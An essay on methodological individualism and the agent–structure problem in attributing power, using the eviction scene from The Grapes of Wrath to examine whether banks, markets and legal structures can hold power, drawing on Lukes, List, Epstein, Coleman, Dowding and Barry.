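# Methodological individualism and the agent–structure problem in attributing power

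## What it means to say that someone has power

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about who or what can have power. Some attribute it only to agents: people, and perhaps organisations, that act on intentions or goals. Others also attribute it to social structures such as markets, property systems and gender norms, which nobody directs but which can limit what people are able to do. The disagreement matters in practice because people often lose options in this way, and it affects whether those losses count as matters of power at all. It is part of the agent–structure problem, the question of how agents' actions relate to the social arrangements in which they act.

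A scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939) makes a good test case. A bank has taken over land from tenant farmers who fell into debt, and it is evicting them because one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families. One tenant tells the tractor driver that he will be at the window with a rifle if the tractor comes near the house he built. The driver, the son of a man the tenant knows, earns three dollars a day and has children to feed. He replies that the tenant would hang for shooting him, and that another man would be driving the tractor long before then. The tenant asks who gave the orders. The driver says that the bank did, and that he would lose his job if he refused. The tenant then considers shooting the bank's president and directors, but the driver has heard that the bank has its own orders from the East to make the land show a profit or close. "Who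 can we shoot?" the tenant asks. The driver says he doesn't know and that maybe there is nobody to shoot, and later that day he knocks the house off its foundation with the tractor.

*Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue between the political scientist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes, closes with a scene that raises the question of whether a tenant is subject to power and, if so, whose. The driver could stop the machine, but only until his replacement arrived. The bank and its creditors in the East are better candidates for having power over the tenant, unless they too are doing only what their position forces them to do. Hayward and Lukes close with this scene because they disagree about whether to speak of domination where no identifiable agent is responsible.

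### Power to and power over

Some of the difficulty arises because the word "power" has two senses. The first, *power to*, is the capacity to bring about outcomes one might want. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this definition in *Leviathan* (1651), describing a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. Causing an outcome is not enough to exercise power in this sense, because the person must also want the outcome. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) imagines a man who pulls out his wallet to give alms and so attracts a mugger. The man has helped to cause the robbery, but he has not exercised power, since he did not want to be robbed. An undercover police officer who pulls out a wallet in the same way to catch a known mugger does exercise power. Someone has a power in advance if the outcome would come about if they favoured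 it, so a person can have a power and never use it.

One party has *power over* another when it can shape what the other does, wants or can choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 formula as a standard statement: A's power over B depends on how far A can make B act in ways that B otherwise wouldn't. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes three ways of exercising this power. A can affect how well B's life goes, alter B's options, or influence B's beliefs and desires. If Alice threatens to have Bob's arm broken unless he hands over his firm's secrets, she has removed his option of keeping quiet unharmed. The bank also limits its driver's options, since he cannot refuse to drive and keep his three dollars a day.

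Theorists disagree about how power to and power over are related. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, starts from power to, which he analyses as the capacity of an agent *v*, within a structural context *c*, to bring about outcomes *O* with the assistance of agents *X* and despite the resistance of agents *Y*. In the eviction, *v* is the bank, *O* is a cleared field, *X* is the driver (backed by the sheriff), *Y* is the tenant, and *c* includes the law of debt and property. Either *X* or *Y* may be empty, so an agent can have power without being able to defeat anyone. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that the two are aspects of a single concept, because power to depends on social relations as much as power over does. Others, including the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, think that the two phrases mean different things.

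Even with that dispute unsettled, the distinction splits the question about the tenant in two. He has certainly lost "power to", because he can no longer farm this land or feed his family from it, and an observer can establish this without knowing what caused the loss. A claim about "power over" requires another party, and with each answer the driver names a more remote one.

### Agents, groups and aggregates

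Whether the bank can be the other party depends on what counts as an agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions. An agent has beliefs (states that represent how things are), has goals (states that represent how it would like things to be), and can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals, guided by its beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. List argues that firms, courts, churches, states and some AI systems can meet them too.

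The argument for treating organised groups as agents rests on how we explain their behaviour. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals to them, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if we cannot make sense of a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has that property. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the economist's model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

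On this account, Steinbeck's bank is an agent. It keeps track of which land pays, aims at profit, and acts through the people it employs. The owners' spokesmen tell the tenants that every man in a bank may hate what the bank does, yet the bank does it anyway. One might answer that the spokesmen have an obvious motive for saying so, and that "the bank wants the land" is only shorthand for what its directors or shareholders want. List rejects the shorthand reading, but his rejection depends on the claim that explanations cannot do without the group's goals, which an individualist will want to contest.

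An *aggregate* is a set of people with no shared procedure for making decisions, such as all the buyers in a market. Lazar contrasts Meta, a company with rules for membership and decision-making, with the users of Facebook, who share no such rules. Aggregates can have very large effects. If enough buyers stop buying cotton, farmers go out of business. But the buyers made no collective decision that a ruined farmer could ask them to reverse.

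The line is less sharp than these examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates it with a classroom. The students could stop their professor from teaching if they all chose to, but in an ordinary class they are a mere collection of agents because they have no arrangement for acting together. If they have agreed to drive the professor out after the next surprise quiz, they are more than a mere collection. The political theorist Frank Lovett describes an intermediate case, the latent team, whose members have not agreed on anything but are poised to act together. For example, when a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet, each diner can expect the other diners and the staff to help get rid of him. Theorists of domination need some line of this kind, because without one everybody would be under the power of every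 crowd that could conceivably form, and the complaint of being under someone's power would lose its force.

### Social structure

The classroom also illustrates *social structure*, the lasting pattern of positions, rules, norms and resources within which people act. Teacher and student are positions. There are rules about examinations and attendance, and norms such as the expectation that students will work hard and show some deference. The teacher also controls a resource, grades, on which a student's later job may depend. Hayward points out that students can still be lazy and disrespectful. They will face consequences, though, and most of them know it. A structure attaches penalties to some conduct and rewards to other conduct, which makes people's behaviour predictable but not inevitable.

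Structures outlast the people in them. When a teacher leaves, somebody else takes over the class and the pattern continues. A structure is therefore different in kind from an aggregate. In a school class, the structure is the arrangement of positions that the students, who are the aggregate, occupy for a year and then leave to others.

In the eviction, the structure includes property and debt law, the reliance on daily wages among men like the driver, and the competition that closes a bank if its land is unprofitable.

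### Holder, subject and source

In a claim about power, an agent may be the *holder*, the *subject* or the *source*. The holder has the power, the subject is constrained or loses options, and the source produces the constraint. The holder and the source can be different, though everyday speech tends to merge them, as do some theorists. Lukes, for example, uses "sources" of power for the agents who have or exercise it. John Stuart Mill lamented the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. He could refuse to use it, but, as Abizadeh observes, he could not get rid of it without a reform of the law. Mill was the holder, his wife was the subject, and the source was a legal structure that neither of them had made.

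In the eviction the tenant is the subject, and nobody disputes that a subject must be an agent, at least in cases of domination. The disagreement is about whether the holder and the source must also be agents. Neorepublicans such as Philip Pettit and Lovett define domination as dependence on the will of another agent or organised group, so they require the holder to be an agent but not the source. They can say that the bank has power over the tenant because of property law and the tenant's debts. Lazar holds a similar view of power in general, arguing that structures often give some people power over others but that only agents exercise it.

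Other writers drop the requirement for the holder as well. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as arguing that market forces dominate people, because a producer must make whatever is most profitable or lose out to those who do. On that reading, the order from the East merely passes on pressure that the lenders also face, and the tenant is subject to power even if no one in the chain could have acted differently.

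A stricter view than any of these would require an agent in all three places. Its defender would have to identify the person or body whose choice produced the eviction, as the tenant tries to do until he has no more candidates.

A view that requires an agent only as the holder of power must still identify that agent. Lazar offers a rough test, on which A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. The driver can affect the tenant, and he could quit, but the bank controls what he does with the tractor. The bank meets the test more fully, though how fully depends on the kind of orders it receives from the East. A creditor's warning leaves the bank some room to decide, while a command backed by the threat of closure may leave it very little. Steinbeck gives only the driver's hearsay about these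 orders, so the scene does not show how much choice the bank has.

### What the concept is for

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, Peter Morriss identifies three purposes for which we need concepts of power. The practical purpose is to know what we and others can bring about. For example, the political theorist Brian Barry says that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. The moral purpose is to know whom to hold responsible for outcomes that affect other people's interests. The evaluative purpose is to judge a social system by how far its citizens are free from the power of others and have the power to meet their own needs.

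The tenant's question about whom to shoot is both practical and moral, since he wants to stop the tractor and he wants the man who is starving him. He needs a name for both purposes, but evaluation needs one only in part. We have to say something about who the others are if we say that the tenants are under the power of others, but we can say that the tenants lack the power to feed themselves without identifying anyone else. The tenant gets close to this thought after the driver has given up on finding anyone. He says that what is happening is not like lightning or an earthquake, because men made it and so they can change it.

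Lukes argues that an agent-centred concept of power serves all three purposes best, so listing the purposes does not settle the dispute about structures. If the dispute were only a difference of purpose, with moralists looking for agents and critics of institutions looking at systems, "I don't know" answers like the driver's would be a problem only for the moralists.

### Agents that are not individuals

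A view is *agent-centred* if it assigns power only to agents. This is a claim about who can have power, whereas methodological individualism holds that the actions and mental states of individuals must explain social phenomena. If List is right, a bank is an agent without being an individual. Someone with an agent-centred view can then say that the bank has power over the tenant without explaining the bank's conduct further, while an individualist also requires an explanation that traces this conduct to the bank's directors, clerks and lenders. Lukes's view is agent-centred in this sense, because the powerful agents he has in mind may be "individual or collective".

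Conversely, one could also hold without contradiction that the property system has power over the tenant and that the actions and beliefs of individual people explain every feature of that system.

The agent–structure problem got its usual name in international relations from Alexander Wendt's *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987), where the agents are states. Wendt compared two theories of world politics. Neorealists take states as given and treat the international system as a constraint on their choices, while world-system theorists hold that the system generates the states. Wendt thought that both had missed how agents and structures make each other. He also called the agent–structure problem the "micro-macro" problem, and noted that it had already become "something of a cottage industry" across the social sciences.

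Wendt calls the neorealist picture individualist even though its units are whole countries, which is a looser use of the word than in methodological individualism. He treats the state as an agent for the purposes of the argument, but allows that one can also see it as a structure of authority within which officials act. The bank is likewise an agent in its dealings with the tenant, but for the people who work there it is also a set of positions, with duties and wages, that others will fill if they leave.

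## What methodological individualism claims

Methodological individualism holds that social scientists must explain social phenomena by the actions and mental states of individuals. It generalizes a rule that the German sociologist Max Weber set out in *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber accepted that people say a bank wants land or a state fears its neighbour, but he held that sociologists should treat firms and states as "solely the resultants and modes of organization" of what particular persons do (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*). An explanation of an eviction then has to cover the actions and motives of people such as a director who fears for his position or a driver with children to feed.

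Weber put individuals first because he thought that only they have motives, and that we understand an action by knowing its motive. Apologising for a cough is an action in this sense, while the cough itself is mere behaviour. List denies that only individuals have motives. If he is right about banks, we can understand an eviction by learning the bank's motive, and Weber's argument no longer requires us to explain it through individuals.

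The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the doctrine's name in German in 1908 and used it in English a year later, but the practice is older. Van Bouwel notes in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate* that historians usually attribute the first exposition to Carl Menger, an Austrian economist of the 1870s who tried to reduce the economy to the actions of individuals.

Friedrich Hayek, a later Austrian, applied the rule to things that nobody intends. One person walks through a wood by the easiest route and flattens the undergrowth a little. This makes the route slightly easier for the next walker, who takes it too, and eventually a path forms. Hayek explains the path entirely by what the walkers see and choose, though none of them planned it. Methodological individualism is thus a much weaker demand than the tenant's. An explanation must identify the people whose actions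 add up to the eviction, even if none of them intended it or could have prevented it.

The philosopher Karl Popper adopted the rule but not Weber's reason for it, since he held that natural and social science use the same method of causal explanation. His student John Watkins therefore had to explain why causal explanations should stop at individuals. Watkins distinguished "half-way" from "rock-bottom" explanations. An explanation of inflation by full employment might be true, but it is only half-way. We reach rock bottom when we can deduce inflation from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. He regarded human dispositions as a natural stopping place because they are familiar to us.

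Watkins's concession about half-way explanations weakened his position considerably. The sociologist Lars Udehn objects that being able to explain something through individuals does not oblige us to do so, especially when the half-way account tells us what we need. For example, violent crime in the United States fell steeply in the 1990s, by similar amounts in New York and San Francisco, which policed in very different ways. If criminologists could show that the cause was a smaller share of young men in the population, they would have made a discovery without knowing what any offender was thinking.

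Jon Elster gave a better defence of the rule in the 1980s. Some Marxists said that capitalists keep a reserve army of unemployed workers in order to hold wages down. Elster asked why any particular capitalist would do that. An employer who stops hiring while another worker would still bring in more than the wage gives up profit, and most of the benefit of lower wages goes to rival firms. Unemployment may serve capitalists as a class, but their shared interest gives no single employer a reason to produce it. Anyone who says that "capital" exercises power over workers by keeping some of them idle therefore needs to explain who keeps them idle.

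### Three theses that come apart

Methodological individualism doesn't seem to imply any particular politics. Elster accepted it as a Marxist, while Hayek and Popper used it against Marxism. Weber called it "a tremendous misunderstanding" to think that an individualistic method implies individualistic values, and Schumpeter said that political and methodological individualism had nothing in common.

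Methodological individualism, Weber's rule that social phenomena should be explained through the actions of individuals, is distinct from two other theses. Ontological individualism holds that facts about individuals entirely fix the social facts. Normative individualism holds that only what happens to individuals ultimately matters. A person can consistently accept any one of the three and reject the other two.

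A person can accept ontological, methodological or value individualism without accepting the other two. A linguist who is only an ontological individualist might think that facts about the speakers of Breton fix every fact about Breton, but explain the language's decline by school policy and migration rates rather than speakers' motives, and consider its death a loss even if it left nobody worse off. A follower of Weber who accepts only the methodological thesis might insist on explaining social life by people's motives because nothing else makes it intelligible, but grant that voting machines as well as voters settle who won an election, and value the nation for its own sake. A criminologist who is an individualist only about values might care solely about how people's lives go, but explain crime rates demographically and think that facts about a city depend partly on its roads and buildings.

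The step from ontology to method is the one people most often take without noticing. In 2011 the sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere argued that social life exists only by virtue of the actors who live it, and that *consequently* we must explain any social fact by the actions of its constituents. Van Bouwel calls this inference from composition to explanation the "ontological fallacy". Watkins made a similar inference in 1952 and withdrew it the same year.

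### The argument from individuals to power

Those who want to show that structures have no power need something stronger than the fallacy. They can supply the missing step with a claim about causes:

1. Facts about individuals fix all social facts.
2. Whatever fixes the facts does all the causal work.
3. So a structure has no power beyond the powers of individuals.

In the eviction example, individualists argue that the county's law of debt and the bank's ownership of the field are fully determined by what every judge, sheriff, clerk, lender and labourer believes, wants and is ready to do. These people also carry out every step of the eviction, from signing the notice to driving the tractor. On this view, "the property system" does nothing beyond what they do, so saying that it has power over the tenant is at best a way of talking about them.

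The claim about causation comes from "exclusion arguments", which List describes in *Causation and causal explanation*. According to these arguments, lower-level causes compete with higher-level causes and exclude them.

### Do facts about individuals fix all social facts?

The usual way to make this premise precise is *global supervenience*. Epstein (2014), in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, defines it as the claim that if two possible worlds match exactly in the distribution of individual properties, past and present, they also match in all their social properties. The comparison has to cover whole worlds because a man who raises his arm to vote has voted only if he is in the right setting, and that setting consists largely of other people.

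Global supervenience is a weak relation. It does not specify which individual facts fix a given social fact, and it implies nothing about explanation. Even so, Brian Epstein argues in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) that social facts do not globally supervene on facts about individuals. Suppose that Starbucks is close to insolvency and badly insured. One night a power surge wrecks its refrigerators and the milk spoils. By morning the company's debts exceed its assets, although its owners, employees and accountants have been asleep throughout. A social fact has changed without any change in the facts about people. Epstein concludes that ontological individualism can be true only if we weaken it to physicalism, the view that physical facts fix everything, which is not a thesis about persons.

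Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, replies that Epstein counts too many properties as social, and that individualists should defend their thesis only for properties that support prediction and explanation across many cases. Economics has theories about revenue, cost and profit but none about spoiled milk, which matters only because it triggers a change in the firm's value, and standard economic theory treats value as depending on individuals. Even technology enters economic theory mainly as knowledge, which people have. Guala aims only to show that refuting ontological individualism takes more than finding a material object in a social fact, not to prove the thesis. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) offers two further replies to the same challenge, so the dispute continues.

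For claims about power, though, Epstein seems to have the stronger argument. The bank can do without its tenants only because it has tractors. If every tractor in the county broke down overnight, the bank would need its tenants again while everyone was still asleep. People would still know how to build tractors, but for a while the bank would be unable to farm without tenants. Capacities depend on equipment, so a theory of power that leaves equipment out will get some of them wrong.

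This need not defeat the argument, because its defender can say that facts about individuals *and the material things around them* fix all social facts. Watkins had already listed "material resources and environment" alongside human beings as causal factors in history. The amended premise still leaves nothing for a structure to add, and nobody would say that the tractor has power over the tenant in the sense that the bank might.

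A harder question is what counts as a fact about an individual. In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (1968), Steven Lukes, who later debated the eviction with Hayward, arranged descriptions of individuals along a scale. The table follows his scale and adds an example of each kind of description from the eviction.

| Examples from Lukes | What the description presupposes | In the eviction |
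| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic make-up, brain states | Nothing about minds or groups | The driver's arm muscles contract |
| Aggression, gratification | Consciousness | The tenant is furious |
| Co-operation, power, esteem | Some social context | The director has power over the tenant |
| Cashing a cheque, saluting, voting | Particular institutions | The director forecloses on a loan |

Lukes then puts a dilemma to the individualist. If explanations may use only descriptions from the upper three rows, the rule excludes most of the explanations we ordinarily accept. For example, a Martian who sees one man mark a slip of paper that another has passed through iron bars will understand what is happening if we say that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal. Describing the men's muscles or moods would not explain it as well. If explanations may also use descriptions from the bottom row, the rule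 excludes nothing, because calling someone a bank teller presupposes a bank. The references to institutions have then "merely been swept under the carpet", and the demand to speak of the teller but never the bank is "a futile linguistic purism".

Power is in the third row, so saying "this individual has power over that one" presupposes a social context in which certain positions count as powerful. Reducing the power of banks to the power of bankers changes who holds the power but doesn't remove that context.

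Still, the dilemma bears more on explanation than on which facts determine which others. Lukes himself accepts that statements about armies are true only in virtue of other statements about soldiers, but denies that the two mean the same thing. The individualist can therefore treat foreclosing and voting as social facts, determined by a vast number of more basic facts about what everyone in the county expects and is disposed to do. But if the individualist counts foreclosing among the individual facts, the claim that individual facts determine the existence of banks is true but uninformative.

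### Does whatever fixes the facts do all the causal work?

An individualist about power should hesitate before accepting this premise, because it also applies to the relation between individuals and their brains. If the facts about people's brains fix their beliefs and desires, the premise implies that the neurons cause the outcome and the director's decision has no effect. The director then has no power beyond that of nerve cells, by the same reasoning used to conclude that the property system has no power. List recognizes the parallel, since the exclusion arguments he discusses set neural causes against mental ones as well as individual causes against social ones. An individualist could answer that minds are an exception, but would have to explain why, since the premise itself gives no reason.

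There is also a direct objection based on *multiple realisation*, the idea that many different arrangements at a lower level can amount to the same thing at a higher one. Guala gives the example of a link between social class and leaving school early. Some poor families do not believe that schooling will get their children jobs, and others believe it but cannot pay. The link between class and leaving school early holds even though the reasons differ. A researcher who insisted on listing all the reasons would have a longer account and might never see the pattern.

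List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, turn this into a test. A higher-level explanation is required, and not merely convenient, when three conditions all hold:

- We can describe the system at a lower and at a higher level, each with its own properties.
- The lower-level properties determine the higher-level ones, but so many different configurations would do it that we cannot feasibly restate the higher-level property in lower-level terms.
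- The higher-level causal relation is robust: it continues to hold when the lower-level configuration changes.

Their example is the hypothesis that democracies do not fight one another. We can describe two countries as democracies, or describe what millions of their voters, legislators and officials think and do. These individual facts determine that a country is a democracy, but countless other combinations of people and procedures would also make it one. If the hypothesis is right, peace holds across these combinations because democratic institutions favour compromise whoever works in them. A historian could explain how one quarrel ended by reporting what two foreign ministers said to each other. But the peace would have held with different ministers saying different things, so their conversation doesn't explain what the cases have in common. If the peace had depended on the two ministers'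 friendship, the third condition would fail and the conversation would be the right explanation.

The tractor driver in effect applies the third condition when he says that somebody else would soon take his place. The higher-level fact here is that many men in the county need a day's wage. Many different sets of men would make this true, and each would supply a driver. Whether the house falls therefore depends on the supply of such men rather than on this particular driver. If he were the only person for miles who could handle the machine, his presence would make a difference. Whether the structure or the individual explains more is thus a question of fact, and the answer depends on what would have happened if someone else had been in the seat.

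The individualist can reply that the driver knocked the house down and the labour supply never touched it. This is a disagreement about causation. If causing something means producing it by pushing and pulling, the driver is the cause. If it means making the difference to whether it happens, the labour supply is a strong candidate. List and the philosopher Peter Menzies defend higher-level causes on the difference-making view, and one complaint against their version is that it admits too many such causes. Faller raises a separate doubt in *Are There Really Social Causes?* Social properties are typically extrinsic, meaning that whether you have one depends on the society around you, and there is reason to think that extrinsic properties cause nothing by themselves. A man is a creditor, for example, only because courts and neighbours treat him as one. Faller's solution is to place social causation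 at the level where the property is no longer extrinsic. For the creditor, this would presumably be the whole arrangement of courts, lenders and debtors, so the solution gives the individualist little support.

Difference-making is the more relevant notion for power. On Abizadeh's definition, a claim about power is a claim about what would happen if someone favoured an outcome, not about who physically brings it about. A director who never leaves his office can have the power to clear a field. So the second premise fails in the sense relevant to power. The definition also creates a difficulty for the other side. The labour market made a difference to the tenant, but it favours no outcomes, so it did not favour his eviction.

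### Individualism with institutions in it

Some individualist replies give up the reduction but keep the rule. Watkins allowed the individuals in a rock-bottom explanation to remain anonymous, with only typical dispositions. "Any man in that position would take three dollars a day" is then an individualist explanation, and it still holds if the driver is replaced, as a statement about the labour supply does. This makes the robustness test a much weaker objection, although the explanation now relies on the words "in that position".

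The American sociologist James Coleman built positions into the scheme. His diagram, which sociologists call Coleman's boat or bathtub, has two levels, with social conditions at the top and individuals at the bottom. *Setting The Record Straight* divides it into a step from macro to micro, a step of individual action and a step from micro back to macro. For the eviction, it could run like this:

1. Low returns on tenant farming and pressure from lenders put the bank's managers in a situation where keeping tenants threatens the bank.
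2. The managers, wanting to keep the bank open, choose to hire drivers and evict.
3. Many banks' choices add up to a countryside without tenant farmers.

A statement that low returns cause tenant farming to disappear would run straight along the top of Coleman's diagram, from one social condition to another. Coleman argues that such a statement leaves out the people whose actions connect the two. The last step, from individual actions to the social outcome, is often the hardest because those actions may combine into something that none of the individuals wanted, as with Hayek's path.

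Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, dates the diagram to a 1986 paper and finds that it became popular mainly after Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg used a modified version in 1998. The diagram is a frame for explanations and explains nothing by itself, a distinction that recurs in *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman's Diagram* (2026). Its individualism is mild. Coleman called his view a "special variant" of methodological individualism, and as Stoltz notes in *Diagrams of Theory*, others call it "structural individualism" because it includes the constraints of a person's situation. Coleman illustrated it with a simulation game, according to Understanding Society's *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012). Players take on roles that define their goals. Those goals can explain every move a player makes, but the roles come from the game.

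Lukes thought this sort of concession was fatal to methodological individualism. Popper and Watkins had included "situations" in their explanations, and he could not see why they still called the doctrine individualism. A situation may be describable without mentioning individuals, or it may be impossible to describe by mentioning only individuals.

Defenders answer that they never promised to do without institutions. Weber's rule is compatible with motives that only a member of a particular society could have. It does not require readers to imagine men as Hobbes did, sprung up like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. Bulle (2023) goes further and argues that methodological individualism is rooted in a form of holism that reduces neither the parts to the whole nor the whole to its parts. *Limits to Levels in the Methodological Individualism-Holism Debate* (2021) reaches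 the related conclusion that the dispute cannot be about which level is the right one, because explanations that philosophers commonly count as individualist draw on several levels at once.

Such an individualist still rules out, among other things, explanations that cite a purpose nobody has, as in Elster's example of the reserve army. The philosopher Daniel Little would relax the rule further. In *Microfoundations and meso causation* (2012), a post on his blog Understanding Society, he holds that every social cause needs *microfoundations*, meaning individual-level events that make it up. We must be confident that these exist, but a good explanation need not describe them. On Little's view, we can explain evictions by the terms of farm credit, as long as we have good reason to think that lenders, managers and debtors behave in ways that connect the two.

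### What the surviving versions imply about power

If we could restate every social fact without mentioning institutions, and if only facts about individuals had causal effects, then talk of structural power would be shorthand for talk about people. This version of methodological individualism would settle the matter, but both of its claims face problems. The concept of power already presupposes a social context, and the causal claim, applied consistently, denies power to people as well.

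Structural individualism and Little's version are much more defensible, and both allow a structure to be the source of a constraint. Someone who accepts either can say that debt law and a glut of labour caused the tenant to lose his farm, as long as the explanation includes what lenders and labourers do. These views place no limit on how impersonal the source may be, but they require more of anyone who also names a holder of power. Claiming that "the banks drove the tenants out to keep wages low" requires showing that a bank had a reason to act that way, and after Elster it is not enough to show that banks benefited as a group.

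The ontological thesis, amended to include material things such as tractors, does even less to settle who or what can hold power. Even if facts about people and things fix all the facts about the property system, the system may still have power over the tenant, just as a director can have power over his staff even if facts about cells fix all the facts about him. Critical realists go further and argue that social structures have causal powers of their own, which their parts would lack if they were not related as they are. An ontological individualist can reject that view, but needs reasons beyond ontological individualism.

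Normative individualism, if it bears on the question at all, supports the opposite conclusion. If all that matters is what happens to individuals, the tenant's loss matters because he can no longer feed his family, and it matters just as much when no one made the decision. That is a reason to record such losses, whatever we call them.

The tenant's case shows how far claims about power can be restated as claims about what individuals can do. "He can no longer farm this land" is already about an individual. To explain why he can't, or what it would take for him to farm it again, we have to mention the law, the debt and the going wage, and the surviving kinds of individualism let us do so. Mentioning them does not imply that the law or the wage has power *over* him. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, denies that structures have power at all, but to reach that conclusion he needs the further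 premise that only something with aims of its own can have power.

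## The case that only agents have power

Dowding's premise that only something with aims can have power builds on Brian Barry's definition of power as an individual's ability to change outcomes, in the direction that individual desires, from what they would otherwise have been. Anyone who has power in this sense must want something and be able to act on it. Markets and legal systems have no aims, so they have no power, however much they affect people. Dowding drew that conclusion in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (2019, first published in 1991). He thought that theorists who map the structure of power easily make the mistake of thinking that the structure itself has power.

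Lukes and Haglund (2005) report in *Power and Luck* that Dowding regards talk of the power of structures as either redundant or misleading. Both complaints make sense in the eviction. If "the property system has power over the tenant" means only that the law lets the bank evict him, it adds nothing to "the bank has power over the tenant". If it means that the system has some power besides the bank's, it misleads us into looking for a holder that does not exist. Dowding can still agree that debt law is a source of the tenant's loss.

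The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on how it defines power. We also say that an acid has the power to dissolve zinc, though it has no desires. Abizadeh calls this capacity "entity power" and contrasts it with the "agent power" of intentional agents. Critical realists who credit structures with causal powers have something closer to entity power in mind, so Barry and Dowding do not refute them by showing that structures have no desires. Dowding also needs to show that we can describe lasting social advantage without attributing power to structures, and he does this with a theory of luck.

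### Power, luck and decisiveness

Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose a landowner wants a low land tax. If she has a 70 per cent chance of getting it by doing nothing and an 80 per cent chance by lobbying, her luck is 70 per cent and her decisiveness is 10 percentage points. Her power, by contrast, depends on how much opposition she could overcome, including opposition she doesn't currently face.

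Dowding defined an actor's power more exactly, as the probability of getting what he or she wants by acting, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other people want. Take a committee of three, Ann, Ben and Cal, who decide by majority vote. The other two members can both agree with a given member, both disagree, or split in either of two ways. If we count these four cases equally, each member gets the result he or she wants by voting in three of them. Suppose Ann and Ben always agree. Cal loses whenever he disagrees with them, but he has as much power as each of them because he has the same vote. Ann and Ben are lucky to want the same things. In an interview with Boag, Dowding said that his idea of luck came partly from this puzzle about voters who are always in the majority. He allowed that such a majority might be powerful as a group.

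An actor's power depends on resources, once we set aside what other people happen to want. Dowding took four kinds of resource from the game theorist John Harsanyi: information, authority, conditional incentives such as threats and offers, and unconditional incentives such as a tax on salt. He added reputation, because someone with few other resources can still gain power by being known as stubborn. For example, a school bully may give up on a victim who never gives way.

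Peter Morriss objected that anyone who reduces power to resources commits the "vehicle fallacy" of mistaking the means of a power for the power itself. Dowding says that whether this is a fallacy depends on how we measure the resources.

### Getting what you want without acting

Dowding's other starting point was British farming after the Second World War. Farmers made up about 2 per cent of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, but both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. He concluded that farmers got their way because governments considered farming strategically important and so had their own reasons to favour it. Dowding calls this *systematic luck*, because the farmers' advantage came from their position in society and was therefore predictable.

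Dowding says much the same of finance capitalists, who do not need to lobby ministers constantly because society mostly runs as they would like. Unlike people who are merely lucky, though, they can intervene if they have to. His test of power is whether a group can respond when someone challenges its interests. If British governments had decided that the country could safely import its food, the farmers' reaction would have shown how much power they had.

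The distinction matters in practice. A limit on lobbying might weaken farmers' position if they won favourable policies by lobbying, but it would change little if ministers wanted home-grown food anyway.

Dowding treats people who regularly lose out in a similar way. He warns against a "blame fallacy", the inference that if some people are powerless, someone powerful must be stopping them. They may instead face a collective action problem, in which each member of a group would gain if all of them acted but has little reason to act alone. Even if every tractor driver in the county wanted the tenants' houses to stand, a driver who refused alone would lose three dollars a day and the houses would still fall.

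One of Dowding's examples is Gary, Indiana, a steel town where US Steel polluted the air. Residents could reasonably fear that they would lose jobs if only Gary adopted clean-air rules. Controls across the United States would have served them better, because no town would suffer for adopting them, and perhaps worldwide controls would have been best if foreign steel then undercut American steel. But the wider the controls, the more people must act together to get them. The residents could therefore have gone on breathing dirty air even if nobody had suppressed their demands.

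### Barry's break with Dowding

Barry himself had warned in 1988 against confusing the powerful with those who passively benefit from what others do, but he came to think that Dowding had drawn the line between the two groups in the wrong place. In *Capitalists Rule Ok?*, Barry (2002) argued that people who own or control capital have power over government even if we never observe them doing anything. Most people accept that voters have power over politicians and that consumers have power over producers. Barry argued that any analysis that supports those two claims also gives the owners of capital power over governments, and that any reason for denying this would be an equally good reason for denying that voters and consumers have power.

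Dowding accepted that voters collectively have power over governments. Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, replied that this was the weakest of the three claims, and that Dowding could accept it and reject the others only by arbitrarily limiting the concept of power. Barry also objected to equating power with resources. Dowding had conceded that people do not always have the power his measure attributes to them, and Barry thought Dowding explained this away by calling whatever they lacked another resource.

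Dowding could distinguish voters from consumers and investors, who are only aggregates, because an election turns votes into a decision. But between elections, the expectation of losing votes provides much of the discipline on politicians, and it closely resembles a government's expectation of losing investment. If that expectation is enough for power, Barry is right about capital, but he has then attributed power over government to people who may be unable to decide anything together. That strains the view that only agents have power, unless Barry's claim about capitalists "collectively" is really about what each of them contributes.

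### Does "luck" take advantage out of politics?

Lukes and Haglund argue that Dowding's vocabulary depoliticises inequality by placing it outside human action and law. They begin with the word "luck", which ordinarily means chance or fate, neither of which explains why the same kinds of people keep winning.

Dowding answered in his interview with Boag that luck is more than chance. Most people would think someone who won a million dollars at odds of a thousand to one was luckier than someone who won a thousand dollars at ten million to one, even though the smaller win was much less likely. This defends his use of the word. Lukes and Haglund are right that calling something luck doesn't explain it, but Dowding's account does not rely on the word for that. In the case of the farmers, the explanation is that governments wanted food grown at home, and "luck" only labels the result.

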